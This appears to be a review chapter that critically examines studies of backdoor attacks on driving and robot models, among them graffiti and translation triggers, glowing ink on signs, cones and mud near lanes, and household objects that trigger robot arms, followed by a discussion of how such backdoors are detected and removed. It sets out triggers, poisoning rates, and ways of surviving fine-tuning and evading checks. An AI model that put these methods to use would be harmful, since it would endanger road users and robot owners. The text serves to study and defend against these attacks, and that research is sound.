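*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* combines a visual trigger with a text trigger. An image generator adds graffiti to walls in DriveLM pictures, and a translator turns the English question into Chinese. The attack, called GLA, makes the model begin its answer with a phrase the attacker chose. The target is a small question-answering model with 235 or 769 million parameters. The paper calls it DriveVLM, but it is unrelated to the system that Tian and colleagues installed in a production vehicle.

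The researchers also tested the graffiti and the translation separately, along with three older image triggers. The table gives attack success rates in percent at three poisoning rates.

| Trigger | Smaller model, 2.5% | 5% | 10% | Larger model, 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 10 | 15 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Translation only | 60 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Graffiti and translation | 75 | 85 | 100 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
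| Patch | 20 | 25 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Blended picture | 60 | 90 | 95 | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| Hidden sample-specific pattern | 35 | 50 | 75 | 60 | 65 | 70 |

All 36 rates are multiples of 5, which suggests 20 triggered test cases. With 40 cases, about half the rates should have ended in 2.5 or 7.5. The smaller model's false activation rates fit 195, 190 and 180 cases without the trigger at the three poisoning rates. Some of the larger model's rates don't fit any such number. One is 0.01%, which would take at least several thousand cases to observe.

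With so few cases, any single row of the table is weak evidence. A rate of 65% in 20 cases has a confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. Averages over the three poisoning rates are somewhat more reliable. Graffiti alone averaged 30% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger, translation alone averaged 85% and 95%, and the two together averaged 87% and 90%.

Adding graffiti to the Chinese question produced one more success out of 60 on the smaller model and three fewer on the larger. These differences are well within chance, so almost all of the attack's success could come from the Chinese question. On the larger model at the lowest poisoning rate, the phrase appeared in 5% of cases with graffiti alone and 6% of cases without any trigger, so the visual trigger evidently had no effect there.

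The paper argues that the graffiti still helps by making the backdoor more specific, since the smaller model's average false activation rate was 0.19% with both triggers and 0.36% with translation alone. But those averages correspond to one and two false activations out of 565 cases. A better test would be to give the model trained on both triggers a Chinese question and a picture without graffiti. If it still produced the phrase, the backdoor would not need the graffiti. That result is quite likely, because in *BackdoorVLM* a rare word often activated the backdoor without its accompanying patch.

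The attack also requires someone to ask the question in Chinese. In a car, the software normally supplies the question, so an attacker would need access to that software. Anyone with that access has easier ways to cause harm. If the assistant takes questions from passengers, a Chinese speaker could activate the backdoor by accident.

Among the older triggers, the patch did worst on both models. The blended picture did best on the smaller model, averaging 82%, and tied with the hidden pattern at 65% on the larger. This roughly matches earlier results for VLMs, which learned a picture spread over the whole frame more easily than a small patch. The researchers think the patch failed because the image encoder, which they kept frozen, suppresses small details that have no meaning. But LLaVA-1.5, also with a frozen encoder, learned a patch once 5% of its training data was poisoned, so this explanation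 can't hold for every model.

Graffiti alone did no better than the patch on the smaller model and worse on the larger. One likely reason is that the image generator drew different graffiti in a different place each time, so the model had to learn a whole category from a few examples. A single distinctive design might be easier to learn and would be less likely to appear on an ordinary wall, which matters in cities where graffiti is common. The researchers painted no real wall, so there is no evidence on how paint, shadows or the angle of a passing car would affect the trigger.

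### A rider who vanishes from the predicted road

Shuai and colleagues also used only edited images, but their BadDreamer attack tests a visual trigger better because it involves no text. In this attack, described earlier, an oncoming delivery rider in yellow vanishes from the predicted road, and a second model plans the car's path from that prediction.

Besides unsafe paths, the team counted how often the rider vanished from all four predicted frames and how often both occurred in the same clip. The percentages below are for clips with the rider in every input frame.

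| Model | Rider vanishes | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5% of clips poisoned | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| 5% of clips poisoned | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

Even the clean model missed the rider in nearly a fifth of the clips, and the backdoor raised that share to more than nine in ten.

Shuai and colleagues attribute the unsafe paths to the vanishing rider. The clean model's figures support this, because most of its unsafe paths came with a missing rider. The model with 2.5% poisoning fits less well. The rider stayed visible in 13.8% of its predictions, and in all of these the path was still unsafe because the car kept going. The path model works from the internal representation rather than the finished pictures, and the backdoor may have damaged that representation without removing the rider from view. Someone who checks for this kind of backdoor by watching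 the predicted video could therefore miss some of the dangerous cases.

The samples are small. Eight of the nine percentages fit a test of 80 clips, which would mean 11 clips with visible riders, but the appendix lists only 14 validation clips with the trigger for one poisoned model and 28 for the other. The 86.2% rate for both failures together has a confidence interval of about 77% to 92% if the test had 80 clips, and closer to 69% to 94% if it had 28.

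Another possibility is that the model learned to erase traces of editing, since the rider was edited in and the edited object disappears from every poisoned clip when the edited frames end. The team's blue-clothed rider provides a control because they inserted it by the same method, in matching scenes and positions. It vanished in 34.2% of clips, so editing traces and a general resemblance to a rider together explain at most about a third of the cases. Most of the effect must depend on something specific to the yellow rider.

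The editing was careful, with sharper shadows in sunshine and reflected light on wet roads, and the poisoned clips covered daylight, rain and night. A real rider is therefore more likely to activate the backdoor than if the clips had used a fixed cut-out. But real riders lean and turn, and four edited frames capture little of that.

### Glowing ink on real signs

*FIGhost* is the only study here with a large set of photographs of a trigger on a real sign. The attacker draws a small heart on a traffic sign in ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp, so someone with the lamp can switch the trigger on and off from a distance. The attacker supplies the finished model, trained on pictures of signs with photographs of the glowing ink pasted onto them.

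The researchers put ink on real signs 60 cm across and photographed them with an iPhone from 5 metres away on a closed road. Using 104 photographs taken with the lamp on, they tried to make two object detectors and two VLMs miss a sign, read a blank sign as a stop sign, or mistake another sign for a stop sign. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%. The lowest rate, 98 successes in 104, has an interval of about 88% to 97% if the photographs count as independent trials. They probably aren't fully independent, since they presumably all come from a few signs, one design and one phone.

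The researchers then varied the conditions for the third attack. All figures are success rates in percent. The baseline is 1,000 lux (lux is the unit for how much light falls on a surface).

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| 2,000 lux | 92.3 | – | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| 3,000 lux | 88.5 | – | 90.4 | 83.7 |
| Sunny | 95.2 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
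| Rainy | 90.4 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 90.4 |
| Foggy | 88.5 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 92.3 |

Stronger daylight makes the ink's glow harder to see, and a weaker lamp had a similar effect. But 3,000 lux is dim for outdoor daylight, which often exceeds 10,000 lux out of direct sun and can reach 100,000 in it. Yet the rates for sunny weather are higher than those at 3,000 lux, perhaps because the sign was in deep shade or the sun was low. The sunny result is therefore weak evidence that the trigger works in full sunlight, and the trend in the other rows suggests that it would not.

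The fluorescent ink should work better at night, but the darkest test was at 300 lux, far brighter than a street after dark. Most road signs also reflect headlights straight back towards the car, which could hide the ink's faint glow.

Success fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. The researchers reply, fairly, that a car acts on a sign only when it is close enough to recognise it, but they used a phone camera. In the training pictures the heart is about a sixth as wide as the sign, so the real hearts were 10 cm wide if they had the same proportions. At 20 metres, a heart that wide would be about 15 pixels across in a phone picture with the 3,000-pixel focal length used earlier. The nuScenes front camera would have to be within 8.4 metres to record the heart at 15 pixels, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.6 seconds. The useful range on a car could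 therefore be much shorter than 20 metres, unless its camera has a longer lens.

The attack also depends on the lamp's distance from the sign. Its success rate hardly changed within 5 metres, but it could fail beyond 20 metres.

Ink that switches on and off allows an unusually good control, because a tester can photograph the same sign from the same spot with the lamp on and then off, so that only the glow differs. The study illustrates that the models read unlit signs correctly but doesn't give a rate for these lit and unlit pairs. It also doesn't test clean models on the glowing heart. A clean VLM might not mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign because of a red heart, but it could well fail to recognise a blank sign or one with something bright drawn across it. Ordinary red stickers would be a sensible look-alike to test, especially as the researchers modelled the heart on real graffiti.

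The tests measured only the model's output, and no car braked in response. A driving system could use a map or a second sensor to reject a stop sign that appears briefly where none should be.

### Cones and mud beside the lane markings

A lane detector finds the painted boundaries of a lane and returns each as a series of points. Simple lane-keeping software then steers between those boundaries, so a false set of points can change the car's path without the system first producing any written advice.

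Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, built the first backdoor of this kind. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying on its side, close to the lane boundary. They edited the cones into at most 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of motorway pictures, and changed the lane labels in those images to point in the wrong direction. In a second version, the full-size images looked normal and had correct labels. The cones appeared only after downscaling, through the image-scaling trick explained earlier.

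They measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction it would take by following the detected lane:

$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

$P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ is the correct destination and $P_t$ is the destination implied by the model's output. On 50 images with cones edited in, the average angle was 18.5 to 25.7 degrees for four backdoored detectors and 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for clean ones. For the version hidden by scaling, the averages were 21 to 35 degrees.

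This is strong evidence that the backdoor, and not the cones alone, caused the error, because the clean detectors processed the same images. An error of 20 degrees would move a car almost 5 metres sideways in one second at 50 km/h, which is more than the width of a lane. However, an average can hide a mixture of large errors and failed attacks. Han and colleagues mention a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but their main results give only angles.

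Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, doubted that such a trigger would survive a moving viewpoint and changing light. They proposed mud instead, drawn as scattered brown pixels with a new shape and position in every poisoned image. They aimed to shift every detected lane sideways by 60 pixels. The table gives their success rates in percent for one detector, LaneATT, with all changes made by software.

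| Trigger | No change | Moved | New viewpoint | New size | Sunlight | Shadow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 93.9 | 53.4 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 76.8 | 52.3 | 81.5 |
| Cones | 94.2 | 55.3 | 64.1 | 92.7 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 78.6 |
| Mud | 94.4 | 86.5 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

These are not shares of images. The measure is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them:

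$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_i C^*_i}{\sum_i S^*_i}$$

$S^*_i$ is the number of points in the attacker's version of image *i*, and $C^*_i$ is how many of them the model reproduces. A trigger that does nothing still scores about 53%. The clearest example is another detector, PolyLaneNet, on which the white patch scored 53% in every condition, including the one without any change. The cones' 55.3% after a move therefore means the attack had failed almost completely, not that it worked half the time.

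Some of the mud's advantage comes from training, in which Zhang and colleagues varied its position and simulated different weather, while the cones stayed in one place. When they replaced the mud with a brown patch in a fixed position and dropped the weather simulation, LaneATT's average score under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size fell from 92.5% to 71.3%. Varying the trigger's position in training had helped the grey square on CIFAR-10 in the same way. Han and colleagues wanted their cones to work only in a particular arrangement, so that ordinary roadworks would not activate the backdoor. But with mud as the trigger, any dirty road might activate it.

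### From road photographs to moving vehicles

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint cones and mud into road pictures so that they blended in. Their attack, DBALD, places the trigger where the detector is most sensitive, so the attacker must know what kind of detector the victim will use. With LaneATT and the same sideways shift, generated mud scored 74.2% on CULane, a public set of mostly urban scenes. Generated cones scored 70–74%, depending on the light.

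Liao and colleagues then photographed two types of real cone on closed roads, by day and by night. The success rate was 57% in these 100 photographs and 62% in 50 photographs with real mud. They attribute the drop to the detector never having been trained on pictures from those roads.

The real and edited figures may not measure the same thing. The edited results are shares of lane points, while the real ones are whole percentages that would fit a count of photographs. If they are counts, 57 in 100 has an interval of 47% to 66%, and 31 in 50 has one of 48% to 74%. If they are shares of points, part of each figure may have nothing to do with the trigger. Shrinking the edited-in mud from 40 pixels wide to 10 lowered the score only to 32%, so the score stays above zero even when the trigger is too small to work well. Testing the same photographs without cones would have shown how much of each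 figure is unrelated to the trigger.

The size test also suggests how distance affects the trigger, since mud looks half as wide at 20 metres as it does at 10. The mud scored just over 50% when it was 20 pixels wide, so mud that works fairly well at 10 metres may do much worse at 20 and be close to useless at 40. The score also fell slightly at 50 pixels, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the mud disturbing the scene.

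Liao and colleagues describe their attack as robust to bad weather because the cones' success rate fell only from 57% to 45% in rain, 48% with blur and 49% when something partly hid the scene. But software added these effects to the photographs, so the results don't show how the attack performs with real rain on the cones or buildup on the lens. The drop in rain is also a loss of about a fifth of the successes.

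Two of the lane studies put a trigger in front of a moving vehicle. Han and colleagues tested a Baidu Apollo car and a smaller unmanned vehicle with real cones in a car park and on a road. The smaller vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This shows that real cones can activate a backdoor learned from cones edited into images, and that the resulting error can affect steering. Han and colleagues don't report how many runs they did, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this happens.

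Zhang and colleagues drove a Jetbot, a small robot vehicle, along a straight indoor model road at 1 km/h, using a backdoored LaneATT detector to steer it. They either placed A4-sized mud stickers on the road or dirtied up to a tenth of the camera lens. They ran each combination 20 times and counted an attack as successful if the robot left its lane.

| Condition | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
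|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Bright light, level camera | 10% | 90% | 75% |

With 20 runs, the confidence interval is 76% to 99% for the 95% rate and 53% to 89% for the 75% rate. Even the lower ends are far above the failure rate on a clean road. The robot's own camera took the pictures as it moved, so the trigger had to work while its size and position changed. None of the reflection, graffiti or ink experiments tested a trigger under those changes.

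The experiment did not include a run with a clean detector, so some of the robot's departures might have happened without a backdoor. An A4 sticker is large enough to cover the markings on a model road, and dirt on a lens can blur them for any detector. Eighteen or nineteen failures in 20 would be a lot for a clean detector, but its failure rate in these conditions is unknown without further runs.

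The test conditions also made the attack easier. The car moved at 1 km/h, so the mud stayed in the camera's view for many seconds with negligible motion blur. The brightest light was about 1,000 lux, and the researchers' own simple program turned the lane points into steering. At 50 km/h, the same patch would be in view for a fiftieth of the time, and the car's software might smooth the lane over many frames or compare it with a map before steering.

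## Robots that see the trigger through their own cameras

As the Jetbot drove, the mud ahead grew larger and shifted position in its camera image. The test is even harder with a robot that handles objects, because its own arm can hide the trigger and its actions rearrange the scene.

The effect of movement depends on where the camera is mounted. If a camera beside the gripper moves from 60 cm to 15 cm away from a mug, the mug becomes four times as wide in the image, and part of it may leave the frame. If the camera is fixed beside the table, the mug stays the same size in the image, but the arm can pass in front of it.

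Each action also changes the next image, so mistakes can build up. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), warns that a single perception error can affect a whole series of later actions. It also describes models that plan several actions from one image and carry them all out before processing another. In these models, a trigger that appears just after one image is taken has no effect until the next, but a trigger captured in a single image can determine every action planned from it.

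As with cars, the success rate on single images can understate or overstate the success rate over a whole task. Suppose a model recognises the trigger in 90% of images, independently each time. Over nine images, the attack is almost certain to start if it needs only one recognition, but the chance falls to $0.9^9$, or 39%, if it needs all nine. Real results would be less extreme, because neighbouring images look alike.

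Most robot studies use a simulator, which redraws the trigger from the robot's viewpoint at every step. This tests the feedback between the robot's actions and what it sees, but usually leaves out lens blur, glare and the camera's image processing.

### Knives and vases in simulated homes

Zhan, Ha and colleagues planted backdoors in VLMs that control a household robot (*BEAT*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They ran every test in simulation. At each step, the VLM receives the robot's current view and a written record of the robot's earlier actions, then chooses the next action from a list.

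In one set of tests, run in the OmniGibson simulator, the trigger is a kitchen knife, which the backdoored robot is meant to pick up and put on the sofa. In the other, based on the ALFRED benchmark and run in the AI2-THOR simulator, the trigger is a vase, which the robot is meant to drop on the floor. An attack succeeds only if the knife ends up on the sofa or the vase on the floor in the simulated home. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. The written record may help the robot continue when the trigger is out of view.

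The team first trained the models on a mixture of normal and malicious examples. They then added contrastive training, which teaches the model to prefer different actions for two images with the same history, one with the trigger and one without. The table gives percentages before and after contrastive training.

| Model and trigger | Attack success | False activation | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
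| Qwen2-VL, knife | 47.6 → 77.9 | 7.0 → 0.0 | 10 → 18 |
| InternVL3, knife | 46.5 → 74.1 | 50.0 → 0.0 | 11 → 23 |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 40.2 → 59.2 | 22.5 → 0.0 | 17 → 34 |
| InternVL3, vase | 69.0 → 80.8 | 81.3 → 0.0 | 16 → 26 |

Before contrastive training, the attack on InternVL3 had a 69% success rate with the vase, but the backdoor also activated in 81% of runs without a vase. The matched road pictures in BadVLMDriver solved much the same problem of activation without the trigger. The team could not use contrastive training on a third model, GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support it with images. The attack on GPT-4o succeeded 32% of the time with the knife and 56% with the vase.

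The true rate of false activations could be around 3% even though none occurred in about 100 runs. The measure counts runs in which the robot's written reasoning follows the backdoor's rule although no trigger has appeared, so it could miss a malicious action taken without such reasoning. Someone reading the robot's reasoning during a real attack might notice the backdoor.

Several of the failures had little to do with vision. In OmniGibson, the robot sometimes started the attack but then failed to navigate or grip the knife. With the vase, however, most failures came from the backdoor not activating, in part because the vase was small or partly hidden.

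OmniGibson also made the knife easier to find by drawing labelled boxes around relevant objects in the robot's view. Zhan and colleagues score activation from 0 to 1, where 1 means the backdoor starts whenever the trigger appears and at no other time. After contrastive training, the two models scored 0.92 and 0.95 in OmniGibson but 0.72 and 0.87 in ALFRED, which had no boxes. The tasks also differed, but the ALFRED results are better evidence of what a robot could do with an ordinary camera image.

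The knife also activated the backdoor 92.3% of the time in unusual places, such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets. That figure is consistent with 24 of 26 runs, which gives an interval of 76% to 98%. In ALFRED, the backdoor activated in examples with a partly visible vase and in others with several vases of different designs. This helps the attacker, but it also means that someone's own vase might activate the backdoor.

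The scenes cover many viewpoints, but the study doesn't give separate success rates for dim light, steep angles or different amounts of concealment. A small amount of further training on clean examples reduced attack success to 0%. This matters because users often adapt a robot model to their own tasks before deploying it.

### A blue mug that survives the user's training

*Inject Once Survive Later* presents INFUSE, an attack designed to survive that adaptation. The attacker plants the backdoor in parts of a VLA that later training barely changes, then distributes the model. *Inject Once Survive Later* tested the model on a real Franka arm after users had trained it on clean data, using a camera that was not mounted on the arm. The trigger was a household object, such as a blue mug.

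The first four numeric columns show how often the robot completed its task, in percent. The last two show the attack success rates reported for INFUSE and an earlier attack, BadVLA.

| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE, attack success | BadVLA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46 | 45 | 44 | 8 | 78.6 | 27.0 |
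| Cover an object with a towel | 24 | 24 | 23 | 6 | 71.9 | 25.0 |
| Put an object in a box | 18 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 88.9 | 57.7 |

The averages are 79.8% for INFUSE and 36.6% for BadVLA. *BadVLA* (Zhou, 2025) had reported success near 100% and robustness to further training. The two studies may have used different kinds or amounts of further training, and BadVLA's result here shows that an attack that survives one kind may not survive another.

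The attack success rates in this table are not shares of trials in which the robot did what the attacker wanted. They measure lost task performance:

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{B_{\text{trigger}}}{C_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\times\frac{B_{\text{none}}}{C_{\text{none}}}\right)$$

Here *B* is the backdoored model's task success rate and *C* is the clean model's. The first factor is the share of normal performance lost when the trigger is present. The second lowers the score if the backdoored model also does worse without the trigger.

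For example, in one set of simulated tasks, the clean model succeeded 96.9% of the time without the trigger and 96.2% with it. The INFUSE model succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger and 2.0% with it, so its score is (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%.

On the real arm, INFUSE's backdoor scored 79.8%, but the trigger lowered average task success by 23 percentage points, from 28.3% to 5.3%. The score can be much higher than the drop in success because even the clean model usually failed.

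The formula can also give a positive score to a trigger that has no effect. In one simulated comparison, a backdoored model completed 76.0% of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger evidently did no harm, but the reported attack success rate was 15.3% because the backdoored model performed worse than the clean one in both conditions.

The real-arm results still show a clear effect. The task success rates are all whole percentages, which fits 100 trials per condition. With that many trials, the drops from 44% to 8%, 23% to 6% and 18% to 2% are too large to attribute to chance. The clean model's results also show that the trigger object did not simply distract the robot or get in its way. Few of the driving studies included a clean model as a control.

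The precise scores are less certain. Two successes in 100 trials give a confidence interval of about 0.6% to 7%. If the true rate in the box task were 7%, the score would fall from 88.9% to 61%, even with the other rates unchanged.

The compression and noise tests appear to have been run in simulation, because their results without distortion match the simulated averages and are far above the real arm's. At JPEG quality 20, the attack scored 87.5% and the robot completed 90.8% of normal tasks. With the strongest noise, both figures were 91.5%. Since the robot still worked well without the trigger, the distortion alone explains little of the attack's success. JPEG also preserves broad shapes such as a solid mug. These tests don't cover glare, motion blur or an arm in front of the mug.

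### Failing the task and reaching the attacker's goal

A targeted success rate counts only the outcome the attacker chose, so it can't be compared directly with a score for lost performance, which also counts failures such as freezing, dropping an object or moving at random.

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for an attack called GoBA. In its simulated tests, a box with a toxic warning label is meant to make the robot pick it up and place it on the right of the work surface. The attacker only adds demonstrations to the training data. On OpenVLA, an open robot model, the attack scored 99.6% by the lost-performance formula but achieved the attacker's goal only 58.4% of the time.

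Most of the gap came from another 37% of runs, in which the gripper touched the box but the robot failed to pick it up or put it in the right place. The model had probably responded to the trigger in these runs, though some contact may have been accidental. Attempts therefore matter as well as completed attacks when testing whether the trigger survives. On π0, a model that generates movements differently, the robot reached the goal 97.0% of the time.

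Zhou and colleagues also found that the trigger's colour strongly affected success, while its size made little difference. The effect of colour is a reason to test real objects under different lamps. The size result applies to objects on a simulated table, where distances vary far less than on a road.

Besides the freezing attack described earlier, *AttackVLA* includes a targeted attack on a real arm. The trigger, a blue cube combined with a special word in the instruction, is meant to make the robot move a piece of fried chicken to a chosen place. The robot did so in 50% of trials, with an interval of 43% to 57% if there were 200 trials. It completed only 60% of its normal tasks, so its limitations probably account for some of the failures.

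The cube may have contributed little to that result. In simulation, the word alone succeeded 67% of the time, averaged over three models, compared with 46% for an object alone and 58% for the two together. The results on the real arm also fit this explanation, since the camera doesn't affect a word in the instruction. The purely visual freezing attack lost most of its success there, whereas the attack that included a word did about as well as in simulation, where it had succeeded 43–48% of the time on the same model. Finding out what the cube adds would require testing the word and the cube separately on the real arm.

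*AttackVLA* also warns that failures may come from a model's own limitations. Without a trigger, one model completed only 14.3% of the hardest simulated tasks, so counting every failure as a successful attack would give it an attack success rate of almost 86%.

*TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a more distinctive behaviour on real robot arms. When a CD is in view, the robot swaps the two objects in its instruction. For example, if it is told to put rubbish in a bin, it tries to put the bin in the rubbish. A robot is unlikely to make this mistake by chance, so even a few demonstrations are good evidence that a real object can activate the behaviour.

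TrojanRobot targets a system with separate programs for planning, vision and movement. The attacker adds another VLM that interferes with how the robot locates objects. In some versions, this VLM follows hidden instructions instead of behaviour learned from poisoned examples. It may recognise the trigger, a CD, from many angles because of its general training, so the result is weaker evidence about triggers that a model has to learn from a small set of poisoned images.

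### Are visible triggers too unreliable?

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, argue that visible triggers are a poor choice for real robots because an object's appearance changes with light, viewpoint, background and position, and because people may notice the object. They instead use the arm's starting position as the trigger. A maintenance technician could set the joints slightly differently, and lighting would barely affect the joint readings the robot receives.

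They compared this attack with BadVLA and TrojanRobot on a small, inexpensive robot arm, using five models and five tasks, and also in simulation. The table shows each attack's success rate (%), averaged over all models and tasks.

| Attack | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanRobot, visible object | 79 | 56 |
| BadVLA, visible object | 82 | 67 |
| Arm's starting position | 82 | 94 |

In simulation the three attacks had similar success rates, but on the real arm the visible triggers did much worse. They succeeded 36–76% of the time, depending on the model and task, while the starting-position attack succeeded 90–98% of the time.

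These figures count any failed task as a success for the attacker. The models with visible-object backdoors failed about 14% of real tasks without a trigger, so the objects account for roughly 42 and 53 percentage points of the attack success rates. Some of the figures from simulation also conflict with that definition. One model with the TrojanRobot backdoor completed 42.2% of the longest tasks without the trigger and failed 57.8%. With the trigger, its attack success rate was only 24.5%, so either the trigger helped the robot or the researchers calculated the rate differently.

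The comparison may also be unfair to TrojanRobot. Wang and colleagues designed it for a robot with separate programs, but all five models here turn images directly into movements. Guo and colleagues must have adapted the attack, and a different adaptation might have done better. They also didn't test a clean model from the altered starting position as a control for their own attack, so some of its 94% could come from that position making the task harder.

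The attacks also require different access. Someone has to adjust the arm to use the starting-position trigger, whereas a visitor could leave a trigger object, such as a mug, on a table. Guo and colleagues reply that factories and sorting centres restrict entry, so placing an object there would also need an insider. That is reasonable for a factory but much less so for a home or a café. Their objection that people would notice the object also depends on the setting, since a mug would not stand out in a kitchen.

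Other evidence supports their view that simulation overstates how well visible triggers work. Like the freezing attack, INFUSE scored lower on a real arm (79.8%) than in simulation (95.3%), though in both cases the simulated and real tasks also differed. But a trigger that fails a third of the time can still be dangerous, particularly if the object stays in view while the robot repeats its work all day. INFUSE also showed that an ordinary object can disrupt most of the tasks a real robot would otherwise complete.

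The cause of the drop is harder to establish. Guo and colleagues attribute it to changes in the object's appearance, but none of these studies reports a test on a real robot arm that separately varies lighting, viewing angle and how much of the object is hidden. The models may have been trained on too few real pictures of the trigger. An attacker could fix that by photographing the object in more conditions, but more training would not help when the robot's own arm completely blocks the camera's view of the object.

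## Checking and cleaning a model whose trigger may be a real object

A company that buys a driving or robot model rarely knows which trigger to test for, and the checks it can run depend on its access. It can look for poisoned examples if it has the training data, and search directly for a backdoor if it has the model's weights. If it can only send the model images and see its outputs, it can still screen each incoming image.

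Researchers developed most of these checks against digital triggers, such as a small square with identical pixels in every image. Wenger and colleagues tried four of them on their face-recognition models, with a quarter of the training photographs poisoned. The table shows what percentage of the backdoored models Neural Cleanse flagged, and what percentage of the images with the trigger each of the other three checks found.

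| Real object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |

### Looking for poisoned training examples

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both assume that a network processes a poisoned image differently from clean images with the same label. Each records the output of a late layer for every training image. Activation Clustering then splits the images under each label into two groups and checks whether one of them looks out of place. Spectral Signatures finds the direction *v* in which the outputs for a label vary most, and gives each image a score:

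$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the layer's output for image *i* and $\bar r$ is the average for that label. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains.

When Wenger and colleagues removed the photographs that Activation Clustering flagged, attack success fell by less than 2%. Removing about 43% of the poisoned photographs still leaves a poisoning rate of about 16%, even if no clean ones are removed, and their attacks worked at poisoning rates of 15–25%. Activation Clustering also had a false positive rate of 58–74%, so it apparently flagged clean photographs more often than poisoned ones.

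They blame the nature of the triggers. The neuron activations for clean and triggered photographs were correlated, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.86. This may be because the network already had a way to represent objects like sunglasses, whereas it has none for a random block of pixels.

The amount of poisoning may also have contributed to the failure. Both checks look for an unusual minority, but more than three-quarters of the images under the target person's label were poisoned. The team trained on about 430 clean photographs of ten people, or roughly 43 each, and a 25% poisoning rate adds about 143 photographs to the target person's label. Testing a digital patch at the same poisoning rate would show how much of the failure is due to real objects.

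A person looking through this dataset could do better than either check, because 143 pictures of different people in the same bandana, all labeled with one name, are easy to notice. For a larger collection, an auditor could use an automated object search like the one described earlier.

Reviewing a random sample of the training images also helps. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 0.3% are poisoned, the same chance requires a sample of about 1,000. The reviewer still has to recognise a poisoned image as suspicious, and in the clean-label tennis ball attack described earlier, the poisoned images didn't contain the ball.

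### Searching the model's weights

Neural Cleanse needs the model and some clean images, but not the training data. For each label *y*, it computes the smallest change that would make the model *f* give that label to any image:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f((1-m)x_i+m\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Δ is a pattern, the mask *m* sets which pixels it replaces, and the last term penalises large masks. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, the model may contain a trigger for that label. The method turns this difference into an anomaly score and flags a model that scores above 2.

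The table's percentages are based on ten models for each object, so Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of the 60 models in total. One likely reason it missed so many is that it searches for a single pattern in a single place. A pasted square fits that description, but a bandana folds differently in every photograph and covers much of the face, so imitating it may take a large mask. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the tattoos were small and Neural Cleanse never flagged them.

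A negative result from such a check is only weak evidence that the model is clean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind. If the check finds one in six backdoored models and never flags a clean one, a negative result should lower that estimate only to about 8.5%.

Later work has improved on Neural Cleanse but has not removed the basic difficulty. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Methods that reconstruct the trigger were arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, but they need a lot of computation. Statistical analysis of the weights is faster and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with.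 In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint for this analysis to detect.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. Finding a pattern that can control the model therefore doesn't prove that someone planted it. The buyer should still want the model fixed, because an attacker could exploit the pattern either way.

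### Compressing or cleaning every input

A defender who can't find a backdoor can try to disable its trigger by processing every image before the model receives it. This can work against fragile patterns, as with the flip-and-shrink defence described earlier, but is much less promising against objects, whose broad shapes survive JPEG compression. Processing strong enough to hide a balloon would probably also hide much of the information the model uses for its ordinary task.

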